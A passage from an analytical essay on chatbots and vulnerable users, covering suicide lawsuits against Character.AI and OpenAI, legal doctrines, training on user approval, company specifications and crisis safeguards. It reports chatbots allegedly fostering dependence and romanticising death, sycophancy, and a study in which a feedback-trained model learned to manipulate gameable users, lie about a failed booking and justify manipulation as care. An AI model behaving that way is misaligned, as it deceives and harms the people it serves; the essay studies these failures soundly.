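No court will do so in this case unless it reopens. Nolan (2026) reported in January, in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, that the companies had agreed in principle to settle this and other suits. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it. The early ruling may also have limited influence. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that such victories could give plaintiffs false hope about how these cases will end.

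### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Fortune (2025) reported that he first used ChatGPT for homework and to prepare for a driving test, and later told it about his mental health. This matches the usual path from everyday tool to confidant. The complaint alleges that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't, and that it also gave him harmful help. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint also alleges that ChatGPT presented itself as the "only confidant" who understood him and drew him away from his family.

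OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported having recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) adds that, according to the filing, he told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer called the filing "disturbing".

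Raine was clearly vulnerable, but OpenAI's gain is harder to identify than the gain in Setzer's case. OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking, so it earns almost nothing from these conversations in particular. It may profit from a warm, agreeable manner that keeps hundreds of millions of people coming back, while a few vulnerable users bear most of the risk. That seems more like negligence or recklessness than exploitation. It would be closer to exploitation if OpenAI's records showed that the company knew dependence was increasing use among distressed people and chose to keep it that way.

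The plaintiffs in the wider litigation claim, in a memorandum filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependency. They list persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a push for longer conversations and round-the-clock availability. Most of these features also have innocent uses (memory is useful to someone writing software), so the list can't show by itself that OpenAI meant to profit from anyone's distress.

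### The litigation in December 2026

On 3 February 2026 the San Francisco court granted a request to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, and paused them until a judge was assigned. OpenAI supported the request, and the Raine family opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) breaks down the first eight. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, only two of whom were minors. In the other three, users sued on their own behalf.

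By December, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central issue is whether ChatGPT is a product or a "software based service", as OpenAI's filings call it (quoted in National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability without proving carelessness. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that one version of that claim is that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. What people reasonably trusted the chatbot to do could therefore become part of the legal test.

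Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. In a complaint filed in October, his family alleges that he had used ChatGPT for schoolwork since 2023, and that it began acting as a philosophical mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. They also allege that it introduced dark ideas unprompted and, when he disclosed suicidal thoughts, romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers instead of ending the conversation. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

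The Habib case differs from Raine's in two ways that could matter. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no other cause, so OpenAI may find it harder to argue that he was already at risk. The organisation also says its coordinated claims concern the design of GPT-4o, but OpenAI had withdrawn that model from ChatGPT in February. If his lawyers are right that the conversations took place over about three months, most of them were probably with a later model, and the family would need evidence about that model too.

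In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI responds to such suits in general by saying that people should reserve judgement because first filings often leave out many of the circumstances. That is fair, and it is equally a reason to reserve judgement on a company's first reply.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and build dependency. Because a claim that a company misled the public depends largely on what it said and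 knew, the states may be able to win without proving why any particular person died, which the families must prove.

### Why a chat log cannot prove cause

Chat logs are unusually detailed evidence of what a person disclosed and how the chatbot replied, and they can help show what the company might have noticed. According to Fortune, OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm content. If that is right, it is good evidence that the company could have recognised the danger, but not that Raine would have lived if ChatGPT had replied differently.

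Even the counts are hard to interpret. According to the Raine complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, about six times as often. But in Volpato's study, chatbots wrote about seven times as many words as their users, so ChatGPT may have mentioned suicide no more often per word than Adam did. Some of its mentions may also have come in messages urging him to get help. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 directions to seek help doesn't show whether ChatGPT undermined that advice in the next sentence.

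Both sides also choose what to quote. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint used selected portions of the chats, and it gave the transcripts to the court under seal. Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because Character.AI called them trade secrets.

Even a complete log would not contain how the person understood what he read, or what happened at school or at home unless he typed it. On his last night, Setzer asked a character what would happen if he came home to it, and it replied, "Please do, my sweet king." A language model could produce that line in a romantic scene that doesn't mention death, but a boy in despair might have taken it as an invitation to die.

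The hardest question is what would have happened without the chatbot. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about nine in every 100,000. In February 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. At that average rate, about 81,000 people in a group of 900 million would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them would have discussed suicide with it, so we should expect to find logs of such conversations whether or not ChatGPT raises the risk.

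Better statistics would help, but they wouldn't settle an individual case. Suppose that a certain kind of conversation multiplied the risk of suicide by $R$, compared with otherwise similar people. The share of deaths after such conversations that would not otherwise have occurred is then

$$1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

If $R$ were 1.5, this would be one death in three, and the logs alone might not reveal which one. (The 1.5 is invented, because nobody has a reliable estimate.)

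Courts don't require certainty, and California juries usually ask whether something was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. A substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause, so OpenAI can't win just by showing that Raine was already at risk. But something generally doesn't count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The families will probably need testimony from clinicians and people who knew the user, as well as the chat logs.

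### Undue influence

The older legal doctrine of undue influence deals with trust more directly. It allows a court to undo a gift or contract that one person obtained through improper influence over another. In English law, a person can raise a presumption of undue influence by showing that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The trusted party then has to produce evidence that she acted freely, for instance because she had independent advice. The House of Lords clarified this in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* in 2001. For some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the law presumes the influence without further proof.

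In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood, gave it her property and later sued to recover some of it. She lost because she had waited too long, but the judges thought she could otherwise have recovered what remained. They did not think the head of the sisterhood had acted selfishly. The case therefore supports the view that a trusted party can take unfair advantage of someone without bad intentions.

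A California case fits late-night conversations even better. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), school officials visited a teacher who had just been arrested and had not slept for 40 hours, and pressed him to resign immediately. The court held that he could challenge the resignation. It listed signs of excessive persuasion, including an unusual time or place, insistence on acting at once and the absence of independent advisers. A griefbot that urged a widow at three in the morning to buy a lifetime subscription before her husband "disappears" would show several of these signs.

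Applying the presumption to chatbot companies would be new. It seems fair to ask the company to explain itself, because it has the logs and knows how it trained the model, while the user may not know that anyone influenced her. Companies wouldn't have to justify every small subscription, because an ordinary purchase doesn't call for an explanation. A lonely man who spent most of his savings on gifts for an AI girlfriend would have a much stronger claim.

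However, the doctrine has a narrow use because its main remedy is to undo a transaction. A court could use it to order the return of money and perhaps cancel a person's consent to the use of her data. It could do very little for the Raine or Habib families, because a court cannot reverse their loss.

### Grief and Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies if the system materially distorts a person's behavior in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, so, as Teo and colleagues point out, a company can break the law without intending to. A pattern of behavior that the system learned in training could be enough to violate the ban.

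Teo and colleagues think that cases like those of the American teenagers would at first sight fall under the ban because of the users' age. But they expect it to be hard to prove that a chatbot distorted someone's behavior, and the Act doesn't make clear where influencing thoughts ends and distorting behavior begins.

Grief and passing distress are not on the list. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which don't bind the courts, a temporary situation such as unemployment or heavy debt may count as a social or economic situation. But the guidelines exclude loneliness and "grievances", which probably means grief, because anyone may experience them. Long-lasting depression might count as a disability, and perhaps prolonged grief disorder might too. A healthy, financially secure widow would probably have no protection under this provision in the first month after her husband's death,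 although a widow left in poverty by the death might.

The guidelines suggest that another provision, Article 5(1)(a), could cover the exploitation of grief or loneliness. It applies to everyone, but only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It might cover a griefbot that falsely claimed to be the widow's husband. It would probably not cover a company that openly stated an unfair price in the week of the funeral, much as the tug's master did.

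Teo and colleagues say this gap exists because laws usually protect vulnerable people by naming groups in advance, so that businesses know whom to treat with care. That makes sense for a supermarket, which can't tell which customers are grieving, but less sense for a chatbot company, because people in distress often tell the chatbot exactly what has happened to them.

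## What an AI system should be trained to aim at

Courts and regulators mostly deal with a chatbot after it has hurt someone. Its developer can act earlier by choosing which replies to reward in training, which makes those replies more likely. User approval is the easiest thing to reward. Users already rate replies with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons at no cost to the company, and a company that follows those ratings can claim to be giving people what they want. But a frightened or lonely person may approve of a reply that leaves her worse off.

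### What people approve of at the time

Sharma and colleagues looked for this problem in real conversations. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. For example, a chatbot might agree with a woman that her sister is plotting against her. It might call her boyfriend a narcissist, so that she stops judging him for herself, or write the message that ends the relationship. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured *potential* for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation could have disempowered someone, whether or not it did.

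They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. About one in 300 conversations showed the signs of severe vulnerability mentioned earlier. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. It was also more common when users seemed more vulnerable.

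Some conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice often won't go back and tell it.

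Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, which isn't surprising because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's expressions of regret. People probably rate a chatbot lower when they notice that it has harmed them, and someone who has just accepted a false belief usually hasn't noticed.

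These ratings show that developers get little warning of this kind of harm from user approval. They don't show that people preferred the disempowering replies, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also accept that some people may have a lasting wish to hand decisions over.

Developers often train on a preference model's predictions instead of raw ratings, so the researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best reply from larger and larger batches. Disempowering replies would have won more often as the batches grew if the model had favoured them, but their share hardly changed. The model therefore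 neither favoured such replies, as users apparently did, nor penalised them. The test was fairly rough, because the model that graded the replies sometimes graded identical advice differently if one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

Approval can also fade, as it did for the relationship-seeking chatbots in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. A developer who tested only the first session would have overestimated the lasting preference for them almost threefold. Participants never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. They suggest that training on first impressions may partly explain the increase.

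### How a small group can shape a chatbot

A simple example with invented numbers shows how training on approval can harm a small group without anyone intending it. Suppose that 2% of users are distressed, and that they rate a clinging reply, such as "Don't go, nobody else understands you", 0.5 points higher than a good one. Everyone else rates it 0.5 points lower. If the chatbot clings to everybody, its average rating changes by

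$$0.02 \times 0.5 - 0.98 \times 0.5 = -0.48$$

If it clings only to the distressed users, the average changes by

$$0.02 \times 0.5 = +0.01$$

Training can teach a model to give distressed users clinging replies even if this raises its average score by only 0.01. Training in effect compares possible replies to the same message, and when the message comes from a distressed user, the clinging reply scores 0.5 higher. Distressed people also tend to write differently from others, so a model can learn one habit for them and another for everyone else. These conversations are rare, so the model may learn the habit slowly, but training still pushes it in the same direction.

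Clinging can raise the expected rating even when the model can't reliably identify distressed users. Suppose a user is distressed with probability $q$, and that distressed users rate a clinging reply 0.5 points higher while other users rate it 0.5 points lower. Clinging then raises the expected rating when $0.5q > 0.5(1-q)$, or $q > 1/2$. If other users rate the clinging reply only 0.1 points lower, the threshold falls to $q > 1/6$.

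The company could easily miss the change, because its average rating goes up slightly, which looks like progress. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will see about two with distressed users on average, and has a 13% chance of seeing none. Looking at distressed users' ratings separately doesn't reveal the problem, because those ratings have gone up the most. A small penalty of 0.3 points for every clinging reply doesn't fix it either, because with distressed users the clinging reply still scores 0.2 points higher than the good one.

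In 2024 this was mostly a theoretical worry, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that it could happen with a real language model and simulated users. They repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users. In one setting, users told the chatbot about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. The researchers made 2% of the users "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging what they were tempted to do. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

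After training, the model encouraged the gameable users and gave the others suitable advice, even when the descriptions didn't say that anyone was gullible. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model scored about the same as before training, presumably because those tests contained few of the cues that set off the harmful replies.

Two attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when they made up 75% of the data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. But in one setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed. Filtering stopped the chatbot from lying that the booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

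Williams and colleagues used simulated users and decided in advance that some of them would reward bad advice. The experiment shows what training can do if such people exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are. The result also depended on the model having clues about who would rate it. Paid raters usually give a model fewer clues about themselves, so it is harder for the model to single out the susceptible ones.

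In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how a production team trains engaging chatbots, reports that models of user approval were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common, so the signal encouraged flattery. They also tended to rate the final answer but not the clarifying questions before it, so the signal favoured long answers over questions. A chatbot trained on this signal might give a suicidal user a long, kind reply without asking whether she is safe.

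The team still uses these approval signals to help rank candidate replies. Developers have an understandable reason to keep them, since *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that two open models generally got better at election and social media tasks after training on feedback from simulated audiences. Sycophancy also persists. According to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), a study in *Science* led by Myra Cheng found that chatbots tended to side with people who asked for personal advice, even when those people described harmful or illegal conduct.

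### Six possible targets

If approval is a poor target, a developer needs another. The table compares six possibilities. $E$ is an average over users, and $t$ is a delay of some weeks.

| Target | What training would maximise | How a chatbot could score well without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | $E[r_0]$, where $r_0$ is the rating a user gives straight after a conversation | Agree with the user |
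| Maximum trust | $E[T]$, where $T$ is how much a user trusts the chatbot | Sound warm and certain |
| Trust matched to reliability | $-E[(T_m - R_m)^2]$, where $T_m$ is how reliable a user thinks the chatbot is in matter $m$, and $R_m$ is how reliable it is | Be unreliable and admit it |
| Retrospective endorsement | $E[r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the rating a calm and informed user gives later | Make users fond of it |
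| Measured well-being | $E[W_t - W'_t]$, where $W_t$ is a user's later well-being and $W'_t$ is what it would have been without the chatbot | Avoid painful subjects |
| Support for other relationships | $E[C_t - C'_t]$, the same comparison for contact with other people | Send everyone back to their families |

Maximum trust is probably the worst of these aims for people in distress, because making a chatbot seem trustworthy is usually easier than making it trustworthy. Trust was also associated with dependence in the OpenAI–MIT trial.

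Training a chatbot to match users' trust to its reliability comes much closer to what warranted trust requires. Suppose a chatbot gives sound answers about business tenders 95% of the time and sound replies in a crisis 50% of the time. If a user thinks it is right 90% of the time in both, her squared error is 0.0025 for tenders and 0.16 for crises. Training on this target would therefore reward the chatbot for warning her about its weakness in a crisis. Once her estimate was accurate, though, training would not reward the chatbot for becoming more reliable. A person can know exactly how unreliable her only listener is and still have nobody reliable to talk to. Developers would have to reward reliability as well.

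The best evidence on how people adjust their trust comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to different versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group (figures from the revised version of the paper). People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice.

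Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people may be misjudging AI's limits, which is possible, but the trial doesn't quite show it. The researchers found no sign that harmful advice was more common when the stakes were high, so it could be reasonable to follow high-stakes and low-stakes advice equally often. High stakes are a reason to check advice more carefully, but the trial didn't measure whether people checked it. People do seem to notice some differences in quality. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people followed moral advice less often when the chatbot gave bad reasons for it.

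### Waiting for the outcome

The last three targets in the table depend on what happens after the conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why waiting helps. Let $U(s)$ be how well things turn out for a person if the facts are $s$. Straight after the conversation, she can only judge by what she now believes about the facts, $b$. Later she can judge by how things turned out, which the researchers represent with a separate prediction, $P$:

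$$V_{\text{now}} = E_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{later}} = E_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

Making her beliefs more optimistic can raise the first value, but it can't raise the second if $P$ doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her. Liang and colleagues therefore trained a shopping assistant on ratings that a simulated customer gave after learning whether the product met her needs. In a study with 200 people, they compared this assistant with one trained on immediate ratings.

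| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share of decisions regretted | 64% | 23% |

The later ratings differed by more than a full point, but the immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer relying only on the immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the better assistant.

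A customer quickly finds out whether a television has the resolution she asked for, but it is much harder to tell whether a conversation about suicide went well. A developer could simulate the outcomes, as Liang and colleagues did, but nobody knows whether a model can predict how a conversation will affect someone in crisis. The developer could instead ask users weeks later, but as already described, those who have died can't answer, and the conversations may have shaped the approval of those who can.

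The advice trial shows how well-being questionnaires could mislead a developer, even though they don't ask people whether they liked the chatbot. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but two to three weeks later the groups felt about the same. A chatbot trained on mood at the end of a conversation would therefore learn to steer people away from discussing their problems. A developer could make a different mistake by looking only at people who had followed the advice. They felt better than people who hadn't, but the same was true in the hobby group, so the advice about their problems may have had little to do with it.

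The trial's results support the conclusion that a high rate of people following advice is poor evidence that the advice is doing them good. They don't show that advice from AI is useless, because the control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial couldn't measure whether both groups were better off than with no conversation. The participants had one session, and most had fairly minor problems. An extra filter also replaced any reply that looked harmful, although only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful.

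Well-being is also too noisy to score individual replies. A simple comparison would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.05 standard deviations (fewer if researchers adjusted for how people felt beforehand). A developer can run a study of that size to choose between two versions of a chatbot, but not to score every reply. A low score also isn't always a sign of failure. A widow who has begun to talk about her husband's death may feel worse for a month, and steering her away from the subject wouldn't necessarily help her.

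A chatbot may gradually replace the people in someone's life. Training it to support the user's other relationships addresses this harm, which the other targets can miss. There is some reason to think this is achievable, since people in crisis were more likely to contact a friend or relative if their chatbot suggested it. But more contact isn't always better. Owen, the participant in Volpato's study who had cut off an abusive relative, would have been in more danger if a chatbot had persuaded him to get back in touch. Developers would do better to count only relationships that the user values and feels safe in, although a chatbot would then have to ask about them, which some people would find intrusive.

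None of the six targets seems safe to maximise by itself, and using them for different jobs seems more sensible. Immediate ratings are probably good enough for deciding whether an answer is clear or too long. Later endorsement, well-being and contact with others are better suited to comparing whole versions of a chatbot before release. For distressed users, a fixed limit is safer than a penalty that higher ratings can outweigh. In the invented example, the developer could reject any version that left distressed users more dependent after a month, however much they liked it. This would be slow and expensive, and the company would have to collect sensitive information to find out which users were distressed.

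### Socioaffective and therapeutic alignment

AI researchers use the word "alignment" for making a system do what people want or what is good for them. Much of this work assumes that a person's goals are fixed and that the system has to discover them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that this assumption fails when someone has a long relationship with a chatbot, because the relationship changes what they want and how they judge what they get. They call for "socioaffective alignment", which would take into account how the person and the chatbot influence each other.

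They call the main danger "social reward hacking". In reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so it can clean up the mess. In the social version, a chatbot uses social and emotional cues to shape what a person wants or perceives, and so gets higher ratings, longer conversations or more personal information at the expense of her long-term well-being. It might make her lonelier and then get good ratings for comforting her. The clinging reply in the invented example is a simple case.

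Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts within a person that developers need to consider. The first is between what she wants now and what would be good for her later. The second is between accepting useful influence from a chatbot and keeping her choices her own. The third is between the comfort of an AI companion and her need for other people. Kirk and colleagues link these conflicts to psychological research on the needs for competence, autonomy and connection with others.

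Their paper describes the problem better than it solves it. It doesn't say how a chatbot should weigh a user's comfort tonight against her independence next year, but it does explain why asking users what they want is harder than it looks. Daniel, the imagined builder who talked to a chatbot every evening, might ask for a warmer companion partly because he had already spent those evenings with one. Kirk and colleagues found greater interest in future AI companions in their trial, which is some evidence of such an effect.

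*The Typing Cure* (2024), an interview study of people who had used chatbots for mental health support, proposes a more specific standard called therapeutic alignment. It means designing chatbots around what psychotherapy research has found to make support effective. Participants found it helpful to type out their distress to something that seemed empathetic and didn't judge them, and some made healthier changes in their daily lives. Others were harmed when the chatbot's support fell short of what good therapy offers.

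Therapy has an advantage over the more general idea because therapists have spent decades working out how to be warm without encouraging dependence. They also expect treatment to end, whereas few companion apps are designed with an end in mind. But therapeutic alignment can't be a standard for every conversation. A man who complains to ChatGPT about his boss while writing an email hasn't asked for therapy, and might reasonably resent getting it. A chatbot also lacks much of what makes therapy safe, such as supervision and a professional body that can revoke a therapist's licence.

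### Who decides what is good for the user

Each alternative to immediate approval gives the developer more say over what counts as a good outcome. A company in California might decide, without consulting her, that a user in Lagos or Warsaw should talk less to her chatbot and more to her family. Many adults would object to this even if the company meant well. A company that wanted to keep its users could also easily define well-being so that its own product improved it.

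Sharma and colleagues take the objection seriously, arguing that people have to discover their own values and that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering her, even if the aim is to help. On this view, a chatbot that steered every lonely user towards a busier social life could cause the harm the researchers set out to measure. They make an exception for acute crises, when they think immediate safety should come first. This fits the earlier conclusion that need can justify influence even when trust isn't a considered judgement.

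In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model that had learned to target gameable users wrote out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often justified manipulating her as being for her own benefit. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply. Still, a chatbot whose stated aim is the user's well-being can evidently use that aim to justify harmful advice and manipulation.

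However, a developer can't avoid the problem by going back to ratings. Training on immediate approval puts what a person wants at one in the morning ahead of what she wants the next day. The company makes that choice for her too, and she may not know it.

The objection is much stronger against some aims than others. A rule that a chatbot must not lie to users, plead with them to stay or belittle their friends limits what the chatbot does without requiring a view about how many friends a person should have or how she should spend her evenings. A rule that a chatbot should make users more sociable does require such a view, and needs much better evidence and probably the user's agreement. Aims that users set for themselves fall between the two. Daniel wishes he could stop talking to the chatbot every evening, so a chatbot that helped him cut down would be doing what he wants. The housebound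 man has thought about it and prefers his companion to a silent evening, so a chatbot has little reason to urge him to cut down.

### What companies have written about reliance

Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) to train Claude and treats it as the final authority on Claude's intended character. Under this document, reliance on Claude is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support and also help her find other sources of it. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion.

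OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as an evolving mix of background values and explicit rules. In October 2025 the company added a section on users' ties to the real world. Under this section, ChatGPT should support people's connections with others and avoid language or behavior that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot.

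The two companies have therefore chosen somewhat different targets. Anthropic's is close to retrospective endorsement, except that Claude has to guess during the conversation what the user would endorse on reflection. This respects differences between people, but it relies heavily on the model's judgement at the point where Williams and colleagues found it could go wrong. OpenAI's target is closer to support for other relationships. It is easier to test, but could suit someone like the housebound man badly.

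A published specification shows how a company wants its chatbot to behave, which is weaker evidence than how the chatbot does behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its specification. In the MIRROR-Eval test, GPT-5.5's most common fault with suicidal users who had no plan was taking the place of human connection, which OpenAI's Model Spec had discouraged since the previous October.

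Companies also publish results from their own tests. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* covers how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm and how the company has reduced sycophancy. Both are important, but a chatbot could pass both kinds of test and still talk in a way that brings a lonely person back every night when she would rather stop. A company would have to follow the same users for weeks to detect this. Neither company's specification states how much weight users' ratings carry in training, so readers can't tell how strongly training for users' approval might work against the written aims.

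## Safeguards before, during and after a crisis

Asking a user what she would endorse is more reliable than having a chatbot guess, but her answer may depend on when she is asked. She can leave instructions while she is well, say during the crisis what she wants, or say afterwards whether she minded what happened.

### Instructions written while well

In a psychiatric advance directive, a person states while she is well how she wants others to treat her in a later crisis. She might list the medicines she tolerates and the relatives to phone. In a self-binding directive, she also predicts that she will refuse help when she is ill, and asks doctors to give it anyway. Another name for this is a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while he could hear the Sirens.

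The main argument for honouring such a document is that it lets a person's settled values decide what happens when she may lose sight of them. Standing and Lawlor (2019) defend honouring it in the hardest case, where a patient refuses treatment while she still passes the usual test of competence. In *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, they have in mind the stage they call spiralling, when symptoms are returning but treatment might still prevent a relapse.

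They argue that competence comes in degrees. A patient may be competent both when she signs the contract and when she later refuses to follow it, but have thought more clearly when she signed. Doctors could give more weight to the clearer decision, or require a higher standard of competence than usual before letting her override a careful plan. The plan also protects what she finds most meaningful, such as her relationships. The interference is temporary, because the doctors, like the official at Mill's unsafe bridge, would hold her back only until they knew whether she really wanted to go on. She could also cancel the contract later.

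One objection is that she may have changed her mind. People do revise their values, sometimes because of what an illness has taught them, and it isn't clear why her wishes last year should override her wishes today. Some people with bipolar disorder value their manic periods and consider them part of who they are. Standing and Lawlor would follow the contract unless there is enough evidence of a genuine change of mind. This rule seems fair but is hard to apply, because someone who is becoming ill can still argue well.

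*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) is the first published case report of a self-binding directive in use. "Jessica", a mother in her fifties with bipolar disorder, wrote her directive in 2021 with a facilitator and her psychiatrist. They postponed one meeting because she was depressed. When she later became manic, she told the doctors to disregard the directive, saying she had been depressed when she made it.

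Her argument was partly true, but the doctors could check it against the document, which contained her own note that the depression had lifted, a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity, and her description of how she talks and behaves when manic. She went into hospital under the Mental Health Act. Almost a year later, after she had recovered, she still held the view she had given before the crisis, that "they need to follow the plan I wrote when I was well".

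A person's later approval of treatment is weaker evidence when nobody asked them beforehand. Jessica had requested the treatment in advance and approved of it afterwards, which makes it much harder to dismiss her approval as a product of the treatment. But this is only one case, and the researchers chose it partly because it captured the experience clearly. They had also helped run the project that produced the document.

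Only two of the at least 13 professionals who dealt with Jessica during the crisis used the directive, and both were from a team with links to the project. A chatbot could consult such a document every time, but it would be much worse than a professional at judging whether she had lost capacity, since it can't see her or speak to her family.

### Trusted Contact

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began to offer adults a simple way to make arrangements in advance. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), it works as follows:

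1. The user names one other adult in the ChatGPT settings.
2. That person receives an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can choose someone else.
3. If OpenAI's software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages her to get in touch first, and suggests ways to begin.
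4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation, if possible in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but it includes no details of the chat.

Naming a contact is like an advance directive in that the user decides on an ordinary day who should hear about a crisis, and agrees to a limited breach of her privacy. If Daniel, the imagined builder, had named his brother, he would have known by the night his firm failed that staff might review his conversations.

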